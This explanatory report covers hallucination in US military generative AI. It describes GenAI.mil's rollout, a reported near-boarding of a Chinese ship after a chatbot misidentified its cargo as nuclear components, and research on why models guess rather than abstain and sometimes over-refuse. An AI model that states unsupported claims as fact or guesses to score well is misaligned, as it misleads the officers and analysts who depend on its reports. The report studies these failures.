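# Hallucination in military use of generative AI, and whether training users can manage it

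## What is a hallucination, and where do armed forces use generative AI?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Its text comes from large language models, the systems behind products such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. These models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. The problem grew for armed forces as the number of users increased. In December 2025, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War) opened commercial models to a workforce of about three million people. One common proposal is to teach those people where models fail. How much this training can help depends on the kinds of errors the models make and the work users give them.

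### What a model does

A developer trains a model on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every fragment of a word that could follow. The software picks one of the likelier fragments, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of these steps. After this initial training, developers train the model further so that its output takes the form of a useful reply, and many products add tools such as web search.

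The basic procedure does not look facts up. A model still gets many facts right, because the likeliest continuation of a sentence is often accurate, but the same procedure also produces false statements in the same confident tone. The element of chance also means that the same question can get different answers. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025), of Tampere University in Finland, asked Microsoft's Copilot which military documents would benefit from a summary. When they repeated the conversation on another day, the list of suggestions changed for no apparent reason.

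### Four cases at a bridge

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Some writers prefer the word confabulation. Inventing a battle for a wargame on request is not hallucination, and neither is abstention, in which a model declines to answer because it lacks the information.

The definition covers several different errors, which an invented example helps to distinguish. A supply officer has to get a convoy across a river.

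- *A fabricated fact.* The officer has no documents to hand and asks the model how much weight the bridge will bear. The model returns a limit of 60 tonnes and cites an engineer survey of 4 March. No engineer surveyed the bridge in March.
- *A misreading of a supplied document.* The officer finds a real survey and uploads it. It sets a limit of 40 tonnes for wheeled vehicles and 30 for tracked ones. The model's summary gives 40 tonnes for all vehicles.
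- *An unsupported inference.* The survey also records fresh gravel on the far bank. The model adds that enemy forces have strengthened the road in order to bring tanks over. The gravel is real, but a local road crew could have put it there. Even if tanks turn up the next morning, the survey gave no ground for the sentence.
- *A correct report of bad source data.* The surveyor meant to type 30 tonnes for tracked vehicles and typed 80. The model reports 80. A tank may go through the deck, but this is not a hallucination: the fault lies in the survey, and a careful clerk would have copied the same number.

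Each case needs a different check. Searching for the March survey quickly exposes the fabrication, because no such document turns up. Opening the real survey at the right line exposes the misreading. The sentence about tanks is harder to catch because there is no line to compare it with, so the reader has to ask what evidence would support it and notice that there is none. Checking the model's output against the document can do harm in the case of the surveyor's typing error, because the two agree and the reader is falsely reassured. The reader would need a second, independent source to catch that error.

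Inference is also harder to separate from hallucination than the example suggests, because staff officers often want a model to draw conclusions. Garrett Lee, who sells security software to governments for the technology company Broadcom, gave a hypothetical case in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An organisation gives a model its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness figures and deployment information, and asks which units will run into trouble in the next 60 days. The answer appears in none of the documents. Lee was worried about secrecy, because the answer may be more sensitive than any of the inputs. It is also hard to check for accuracy. The assessment is sound if the underlying figures support it and the model marks it as a judgement, but somebody has to go back through all the datasets to see whether they do.

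Three more terms recur in this report. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when evidence contradicts it. Grounding means supplying a model with retrieved documents and having it answer from them. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Scaffolding is the wider set of safeguards around the model and its user: grounding, automatic checks, interface design and review procedures.

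The Pentagon has relied on grounding from the start. When its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) launched its model platform, it claimed in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) that grounding a model through retrieval and a link to Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". It published no measurement with the claim. The bridge example gives some reason for caution, because even when an officer grounds the model by uploading the survey, the model can still misread the limit or repeat the surveyor's mistake.

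### GenAI.mil

The platform, GenAI.mil, opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, promised that three million employees, service members and contractors would have it on their desktops by the end of that week, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025). In a memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to log in and bring AI into their work immediately, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (2026).

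OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, joined the Pentagon's generative AI portal on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, explains why Anthropic's Claude did not. Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district judge ruled in August that the designation was illegal, but a second case was still before an appeals court in September.

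All the models on GenAI.mil are cleared for Controlled Unclassified Information at Impact Level 5, a grade in the Pentagon's cloud security scheme. This means users may enter sensitive material that is not public, but nothing classified. A person familiar with the military's use of OpenAI's products told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is unclassified.

Most of the growth in GenAI.mil's user numbers came in the first two months after its launch, though officials have not always counted users in the same way. They agree that only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before the platform existed. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than a million unique users two months after the launch. The total passed 1.3 million within five months, according to the Department of War's *Classified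 Networks AI Agreements*, and CDAO (2026) gave a figure of 1.6 million on 23 June. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported almost 1.7 million on 2 July, and MeriTalk still put the figure at just over 1.7 million at the end of August.

These totals count anyone who has ever used the platform. Fewer people use it regularly, and officials have given conflicting figures for how many. Michael claimed in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", but that number fits the running total of everyone who had tried it. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, gave a more careful account on 22 September, saying that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million of them used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). One day later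 Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, spoke of up to 2 million people a week (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Official*). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher weekly figure.

The two figures conflict, because a weekly count of people cannot exceed the number who have ever logged in. Mazol may have been repeating the August total after ChatGPT and Grok had drawn in new users, or Stanley may have been counting something other than individuals. Mazol's figures are safer to use until someone reconciles the two.

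### From job descriptions to strike timing

Most of the everyday work on GenAI.mil is drafting. In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), Michael gave two examples, a job description and an annual report to Congress. For the report, staff load the source papers into the model and get a draft in five hours instead of 200. He meant this as an illustration and did not say how many errors such drafts contain. Some managers now require staff to use the tool. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, one official told Vincent (2026) that subordinates may not bring a product into the office without running it through AI at least once.

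Users have also built agents, which are models set up to carry out a particular task, often in several steps. DefenseScoop counted more than 100,000 of them by June. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, described two at an AI conference in Virginia, MeriTalk reported. One agent cut the time needed for spot reports (short first accounts of an event) from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds for the team that protected the football World Cup. Another cut a cyber workflow at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. These figures, too, measure time. When a report takes 90 seconds, people have less chance to notice a wrong street name, unless they spend the time saved on checking.

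Research is the next large use. In June the CDAO announced that GAMECHANGER, the department's search tool for policy documents, would move to GenAI.mil. A defence official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for work on text. The Army has a narrower tool for its recruiters, a chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star, which answers questions such as which waiver an applicant needs. It is grounded in a small, curated collection of approved Army guidance.

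Generative AI is attractive in intelligence work because it can process large volumes of material. Johansson and Riihonen list translating intercepted or published text, finding patterns across large collections, and summarizing reports as possible uses. They drew the list from Copilot's output and then assessed it, so it does not document actual use. Planning is closer to actual use. When the Pentagon announced ChatGPT Mil, it listed planning among the product's purposes, along with policy, logistics and administration, though only for unclassified documents. Researchers have gone further and used models to generate and compare courses of action, the plan options a staff presents to a commander.

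Targeting is the most sensitive use, and officials say the least about it. Michael said in June that specialists still draw up target lists "independent of AI". He said AI could advise when to strike a target that someone else has selected, given the weather and the positions of American and allied forces, so that the strike uses fewer resources and does not hit friendly troops. He did not specify whether a language model or other software does this. If it is a language model, having people draw up the target list is only a partial safeguard, because a false statement about an allied unit's position would enter the process after the list is complete.

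### The classified networks

This kind of work runs on separate networks for secret and top-secret material, not on GenAI.mil. Commercial models reached those networks earlier, by another route. Claude was used there inside the Maven Smart System, a military data platform from Palantir, and TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* mentions its use during the conflict with Iran and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

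On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with other suppliers: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection, SpaceX and, some hours later, Oracle. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that the two security grades involved are Impact Level 6, which covers secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. The stated purposes, which are much closer to combat than writing a job description, were to combine data, improve understanding of a situation and support decisions in "complex operational environments".

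At the time of the announcement, some of the companies had contracts, others were still settling details, and the Pentagon gave no dates for when the models would be available. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) adds that it was unclear how the department would use them. In September, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had shifted away from Anthropic, that the Maven part had shifted months before, and that Maven's users had by then tried ChatGPT and Grok. Later that month, however, Mazol still described the spread of frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks as something the department was going to do. The department therefore does use generative AI for classified work, but nobody outside it can say how many people are involved or how the use is divided among tasks.

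### Outside the United States

Published evidence from other countries is more about research than daily use. Johansson and Riihonen asked Copilot to summarise a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report. It did well and kept the essential points when they asked for other lengths and formats. They concluded that armed forces could directly adopt generative AI for summarising and drafting, but had severe concerns about access and about operational security in commercial clouds. Their Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how well current systems perform.

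A NATO research task group, IST-207, studies military applications of large language models. Its members follow the commercial market and try to work out which civilian uses would carry over to military work. Their public project description lists hallucination and political bias among the behaviours of commercial models that are especially unwelcome in a military setting.

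## How did a chatbot's false claim nearly lead US forces to board a Chinese ship?

Armed forces seldom publicise their mistakes with generative AI, but one serious mistake became public because people who knew about it talked to journalists. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 18 September 2026) describes an episode from that spring, during the war with Iran. US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had taken this false claim from a chatbot. Officials discovered the error shortly before the operation was due to begin.

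CNN did not name its sources, and they did not all confirm the same details. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints the relevant passages. Four people confirmed the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said military planes were already in the air. Many retellings quote the claims that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", but both came from one person.

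No official has confirmed the account on the record. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that CNN received no reply to its request for comment from the Pentagon or US Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters that supplied the underlying intelligence. The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* attributes the episode to the Department of War but quotes no statement from it, which makes the attribution weak support. NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War*, published in October, still relies on CNN alone and mentions no inquiry or correction.

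### From the manifest to the false claim

The incident began when an analyst started working with intelligence reports that Special Operations Command Pacific had produced about a ship's manifest, the document that lists its cargo. CNN described the person as "a special operations command analyst" without specifying which command. Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine* places the analyst at the Pacific command's Hawaii headquarters, but CNN placed only the intelligence there.

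At this point the analyst could still have read the reports line by line. Someone who later received only the finished product could have done the same if it cited the reports and they had access to them. CNN's sources did not describe the product's citations or say what the manifest listed and whether it was accurate.

The analyst then asked a chatbot about the reports, according to Novosti's *Umalo da izbije rat SAD i Kine*, a Serbian retelling that follows CNN closely. The exact questions are not public, but their wording could matter a good deal. "What is this item?" is neutral, while "Could this item be used in a nuclear weapons programme?" invites a yes, since many ordinary industrial goods could be. The analyst knew what kind of question the chatbot had been asked, but later readers of the analysis could have learned this only by asking the analyst or finding a saved copy of the conversation.

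To answer, the chatbot combined "open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence", according to CNN, as quoted in Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. Open-source intelligence comes from public material, and signals intelligence from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. Ynetnews adds that the secret intelligence was held in government databases. In most accounts the software combined the two, but The Indian Express reports that the analyst fed both into the chatbot. An analyst who chose the material would have known what the model was working from, but if the software retrieved it, the analyst might not have known which intercepts the answer was based on without looking them up.

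The model seems to have had real documents to work from, so this was a failure of a grounded model, or at least something close to one. Combining public shipping records with intercepts also made the claim harder for others to check, because only people with the right clearance can read an intercept. Using two kinds of source can also make it look as though each confirms the other. The cargo claim may have appeared in neither, and a reader would have had to open both to find out.

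The resulting claim was that the ship carried components of a nuclear weapons programme. Nothing in the claim itself would have shown readers that it was wrong, but they could have asked for the evidence just because the claim was grave and made in the middle of a war.

### Invention or misreading?

CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, so outsiders can't tell what kind of error the chatbot made. If the manifest listed steel pipe for a water plant, for example, the chatbot might have fabricated an entry for centrifuge parts, misread the pipe's product code, or reported the pipe correctly but added, without support, that the buyer meant to use it for enriching uranium.

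As in the bridge example, anyone who opened the document could catch a fabrication or a misreading, but only somebody who knew what such pipe is for and who was buying it could test the claim about the buyer. The sources blamed the chatbot, so it probably did not just repeat a mistake in the manifest or an intercept.

Several retellings say, without evidence, that the chatbot made something up. Business Today wrote that the system "invented" a detail, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* said that it "made up a conclusion". CNN wrote that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material the ship was carrying", which suggests that it mistook a real item for something else, perhaps through a misreading or an unsupported inference. But CNN's wording is a journalist's summary of what unnamed people said, so the choice of verb is weak evidence.

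### How a chatbot's answer became an intelligence report

The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. According to Ynetnews, military decision-makers are used to treating reports in this format as reliable. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* says the officials who received this one treated it as regular intelligence.

The second use of AI may have worked exactly as intended. If the model was asked to put the analyst's notes into the standard layout and did so, it made no new error. It copied the old one, and anyone who compared the report with the notes would have found that they agreed. But the claim now looked like part of an ordinary report, without the reminder of its source that a chat window gives.

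The report's recipients do not seem to have known that a chatbot had produced its central finding, since officials learned of the chatbot's role only when they looked into the report just before the operation. Either the report carried no notice that AI had helped to write it, or it carried one that nobody acted on. CNN's sources did not specify which. The first failure would call for a rule requiring disclosure, and the second for some way of making people heed the disclosure.

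How the report got from the analyst to its recipients is the least documented part of the episode. A supervisor may have approved it without opening its sources, or the analyst may have sent it out directly. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* points out that there is no information about which checks the report went through or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced an error. The analyst may have reread the manifest and still accepted the chatbot's interpretation of it.

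### The preparations and the late check

After the report circulated, the military began planning to intercept the ship, and a boarding party was getting ready and aircraft were in the air. Business Today adds that high-level commanders authorised the interception. The passages of CNN's story that Slashdot reprinted mention a planned operation but no such order, so it is unclear how high in the chain of command the decision was made.

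The boarding party was further from the evidence than anyone else. Its members could know the ship, the task and the stated reason for it, but they could hardly have inspected an intercept or questioned the analyst. The planners could have asked for the sources behind the claim, but CNN's sources did not mention any of them doing so early on.

Just before the operation, officials "dug deeper into the report" and found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts" with the discovery, a detail missing from the CNN passages on Slashdot. The reason for the check is not public, which makes it hard to judge how well the system worked. If procedure required officials to re-examine the intelligence before any boarding, a safeguard worked, though very late. If one official happened to feel uneasy, the outcome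 owed more to luck, and a similar error might be missed next time.

Officials rejected the claim before anyone had boarded the ship and seen the cargo, so they must have had enough material to show that the claim was wrong, or at least unsupported. Some of that material had probably been available when the analyst wrote the report, and checking it then could have kept the error from reaching the planners.

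The sources' account supports the claim that US forces came close to an armed boarding on false grounds. The evidence for how close the two countries came to war is weaker, and how China would have responded is a guess. CNN itself judged that any operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked spiralling into armed conflict. The Maritime Executive expected a significant diplomatic incident had the boarding gone ahead, and concluded that because officials caught the error in time, the result was wasted resources. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* referred to World War III, which goes well beyond what any source told CNN.

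### The tool and the analyst

CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The New Republic said it might have been GenAI.mil but that this was unclear. One reason to doubt it is that GenAI.mil is cleared only for sensitive unclassified material, so an analyst who used it with secret intercepts would have broken the rules. A system on a classified network, with its own access to government databases, better fits the description of the chatbot, though that description is second-hand.

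Knowing who owned the tool might not reveal much about its quality. According to Business Today, a former senior US official told CNN that internal government tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The model's version would be more informative, because newer models tend to make fewer errors of some kinds, but that is also unknown. The episode therefore shows that at least one system in use in the spring of 2026 could make an error this serious, but not how often any particular system makes errors.

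None of the accounts describes the analyst's training, so the case offers limited evidence on whether teaching users works. The analyst may never have heard of hallucination, which would be an argument for basic instruction, or may have taken a course on it the month before and sent the report out anyway, which would be an argument against relying on instruction.

### Other errors, haste and younger analysts

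One source told CNN that the ship was not an isolated case. According to the Indian Express's fuller account of the remark, similar hallucinations have turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community since these tools became common. The source gave no number and described no other incident, so the remark is a reason to look for more cases but gives little evidence of how frequent they are.

Several veteran intelligence officials thought the technology puts analysts under pressure to produce and distribute intelligence faster, which raises the risk of mistakes. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one source told CNN. The officials also thought younger analysts, who are more used to such tools, may be more inclined to trust them without enough scrutiny. The point about haste is plausible, given how strongly the Pentagon is pushing its staff to adopt AI. The point about age is the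 officials' impression of their juniors, and they gave no figures to support it. No account gives the age of the analyst in this case, so there is no reason to treat the episode as an example.

Officials also said that different parts of the military and the intelligence community use different tools under different instructions and safety standards, and that no single standard governs how staff must verify the tools' output before using it in an operation. The analyst's office may not have had a rule that applied, so it is hard to say whether the analyst broke one.

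People also misidentify things without chatbots. According to The Western Journal, in 2021 Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, cited an analysis of civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan. Mistaken identification of targets accounted for roughly half of the casualties it examined, and Work argued that AI could eventually reduce such deaths. Human error doesn't excuse the report on the ship, but one bad report can't show whether analysts make more errors with chatbots than without them. Finding out would require comparing the two on similar work.

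### When not to use a chatbot

Justin Lynch is senior director for defense at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. In a Daily Caller News Foundation interview carried by The Western Journal, he said that both staff and leaders need training in when to use certain types of AI and when not to. Based on public accounts, he thought that an analyst had used a chatbot to help write the report, and that the tool was not necessarily designed for the targeting process. He said it "probably shouldn't have been used in the way that it was being used".

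In the same article Tyler Saltsman, who runs the defence software company EdgeRunner AI, argued for replacing general-purpose systems with smaller models trained for military missions, which his company sells. The episode is not evidence for or against such models, because nobody outside the government can say which model failed.

Lynch's advice is sensible but harder to follow than it sounds. An analyst who asks a chatbot about a cargo list is doing research, and the Pentagon provides these models partly for research. The question became part of a targeting decision only later, when other people read the answer and began planning to board the ship. A rule against using chatbots for targeting might not have stopped the analyst, who may not have thought of the work as targeting. To follow Lynch's advice, the analyst would have had to foresee what others might do with the answer.

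## Why do models state falsehoods, and how often?

The public accounts of the ship incident don't explain why the chatbot made the error, but researchers can say more about why language models in general state falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two causes. Initial training leads a model to produce some false statements even if everything it learns from is true, and the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

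"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, an open model from China, was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's lead author, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

### Why error-free training still produces errors

The argument starts from a simpler task than writing, in which a program sorts statements into true and false. Half the statements are true, and the other half are false ones picked at random. Producing a true statement requires choosing it over the false alternatives, so a model that cannot tell people's correct birthdays from incorrect ones cannot reliably state the correct ones either.

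To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues turn the model itself into the sorter. A model assigns a probability to every possible statement. The sorter accepts a statement if its probability is above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of possible false statements, and rejects it otherwise. When the sorter accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement more probability than the cut-off and will produce it some of the time. When the sorter rejects a true statement, the model has given it too little probability. Probabilities must add up to 1, so most of what is missing from the true statements has gone to false ones. Either way, mistakes in sorting become false statements in writing:

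rate of false statements ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

The 2 is there because each kind of statement makes up only half of the list. V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for one right one. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and how often such statements occur in the kind of text it learned from. If the sorter gets 10% of the list wrong and both corrections are close to zero, at least 20% of the model's statements are false.

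Initial training tends to shrink δ, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down. Learning to predict text well therefore contributes to false statements. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no false statements, but it would be useless at predicting text.

Kalai and colleagues do not conclude that every system must hallucinate. A program could avoid this by looking up a fixed set of questions in a database, using a calculator for sums and answering "I don't know" to everything else. Their proof applies to the base model, before developers train it further. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors, and they expect higher rates from real text, which contains many.

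### Facts that appear only once

The sorting task is easy where there is a pattern to learn, which is why models rarely misspell words. Some other errors come from how a model works. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, because models process text in fragments (here D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

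A model can't infer a person's birthday from other facts about them. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the share that appear exactly once in the training text sets an approximate minimum for the base model's hallucination rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

Facts that appear only once in a training text matter because they indicate how much the text leaves out. Alan Turing devised a method for estimating this. Suppose the text mentions the load limits of bridges 1,000 times, and 200 of these mentions are of bridges that appear only once. Turing's method estimates that about 200 of the next 1,000 mentions would be of bridges new to the model. The model has learned how sentences about load limits are written, so it can supply a plausible number of tonnes for any of these bridges, but it has no information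 about which number is right.

By the same reasoning, a base model should be much more reliable on facts that many documents repeat. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong. A staff officer could expect better answers about the weight of a well-known tank than about a bridge on a minor road, although the two answers would sound equally confident.

### Tests that reward a guess

Developers train the base model further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks work against this effort. Most give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though its marking guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

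Suppose a model has an answer that is 25% likely to be right. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0, guessing averages 0.25 points, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, guessing averages 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 3 = −2 points, so the model should abstain. The table gives the average score for a guess at three levels of confidence.

| Chance that the guess is right | Wrong answer costs 0 | Costs 1 | Costs 3 | Costs 9 |
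|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −6.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

For guessing to be worthwhile only when a model's confidence is above t, a test should deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At 75% confidence, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, gives the correct figure.

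They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when errors do little harm and abstain when they do a lot. No single penalty suits every use. They point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift, and that overstating the limit is especially bad. Overstating the capacity of a bridge would also be especially bad.

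The *Nature* paper includes an experiment with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The models answered SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In one condition each model answered normally. In the other it produced two independent answers, judged whether they agreed, and abstained if they did not. This simple check reduced errors, but it also reduced the number of right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the researchers stated the scoring in each question and marked accordingly, the check improved the score of every model at every penalty. (Where errors cost nothing, they changed the check so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.)

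Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points. The instructions stated the penalty, yet the models would have done better by declining every question. The researchers used default settings and did not design the experiment to rank the models, but it shows that in late 2025 and early 2026, telling leading models to be careful was not enough to stop them from guessing too often.

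### What the account leaves open

The mathematics supports the claim about base models more strongly than the experiment supports the claim about tests. The experiment shows which scoring rule would favour a particular check, but not that developers who changed their tests would get more truthful models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, and says only that they set the wrong incentives.

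It is also difficult to define a fact. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, on which this work builds, contains no separate definition of truth. In that theory, a statement is a fact if it belongs to the body of documents from which the training text comes. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper avoids part of the problem by defining errors as falsehoods and assuming that all the training text is valid. That assumption fits intelligence reporting poorly, since some sources are mistaken and others lie.

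The account also treats all wrong answers alike. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found that small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answers while its overall accuracy stays about the same. They concluded that many hallucinations are random guesses rather than persistent misconceptions. The difference matters to a user who tries to check an answer by asking again. The answers for Kalai's birthday changed from July to June to January, which would alert anyone who asked twice, but a model that has learned a common mistake will repeat it every time.

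Abstaining can reduce hallucination, but models can do it too often. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of linked facts, compares two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Both gave an adequate description of the subject for 38.8% of the questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often. Other models declined too often, with GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declining about half of the questions. An officer who gets no answer half the time may well stop asking or switch to a tool that answers more freely.

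Tests can separately measure whether a model declines the questions it should. *Know2Guess* (2026) mixes questions that a model should answer with questions that it should decline. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have, but also 36% of those it should have answered. The newer Qwen3.5-9B declined 92% of the questions it should have and under 6% of those it should have answered. Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have. These are all small models that anyone can download, so the percentages do not apply to the large commercial models that the Pentagon uses.

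### What a "hallucination rate" counts

Published hallucination rates differ mainly in what they divide the number of wrong answers by. For example, if a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, answers 44 incorrectly, and abstains on 6, its wrong answers are 44% of all the questions, about 47% of the 94 it attempted, and 88% of the 50 it did not answer correctly.

The testing company Artificial Analysis uses the last calculation in its widely used benchmark, *AA-Omniscience*. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. It measures how often a model that lacks the right answer makes something up instead of admitting this, not how often a user will receive a false answer.

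The hallucination rate can rise while a model becomes more accurate. Suppose a later version gets 80 questions right and 18 wrong, and abstains on two. Its hallucination rate is 90%, because it answered wrongly on 18 of the 20 questions it didn't get right. That is slightly worse than before, but it gives fewer than half as many wrong answers. But a user who asks mostly about obscure matters, where the model seldom knows the answer, will get wrong answers at a rate much closer to 90%.

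Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score from −100 to 100, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise abstention. The first invented model would score 6. The original benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. A language model wrote the questions from authoritative sources, which made it possible to produce so many, but some may be faulty.

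### Reading the 88% figure for Gemini

Commentators have cited a hallucination rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on this benchmark, sometimes in connection with GenAI.mil. The rate covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly, so it does not mean that 88% of all its answers are false. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis listed the model's accuracy as 56%, which leaves 44 of every 100 questions without a right answer. If the model answered 88% of those wrongly, it gave about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions.

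The model's net score leads to a similar result. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a score of 13 soon after the benchmark's launch. With that score and a hallucination rate of 88%, the model must have given about 54 right answers and 41 wrong ones per 100 questions. Its net score was the highest of the 40 models tested, only four of which scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly than its rivals, but it seldom declined to answer when it did not have the correct answer.

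About 40 wrong answers in 100 is still a bad result, but the questions were difficult and the model had to answer from memory. The Pentagon's version can also use Google Search, which should lower the error rate for questions that public web pages answer. The name Gemini for Government doesn't identify which Gemini model the product uses, and Google may have changed the model since the launch. Although the 88% is good evidence that one model guessed too readily, it is a weak basis for estimating how often GenAI.mil gives users false answers.

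Live in the Future, a blog, made the same mistake with another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It divided the model's hallucination rate of 86% by its accuracy of 57% and concluded that the model gives about 1.5 false answers for every right one. But the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that the model did not get right, so the model gave about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions, or 0.65 for every right one. This agrees with the net score of 20 (57 right minus 37 wrong) that Artificial Analysis published for it.

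### Recall in late 2026

The lowest hallucination rate of any model fell from 17% in April, for a version of Grok 4.20, to 4% in October 2026, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October revision of the test, puts Gemini 4 Carbon second at 11% and Command A+ third at 14%. An easier test does not explain the improvement, because Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, and most models therefore score lower on the revised test than on the original.

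Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy but gives more wrong answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the highest net score. Claude's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 imply about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Gemini's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply about 59 right answers and only 5 wrong ones, with the remaining 36 or so unanswered or answered in part. A user who can easily check an answer might prefer Claude because it gives more right ones, but someone about to send a convoy over a bridge should prefer Gemini.

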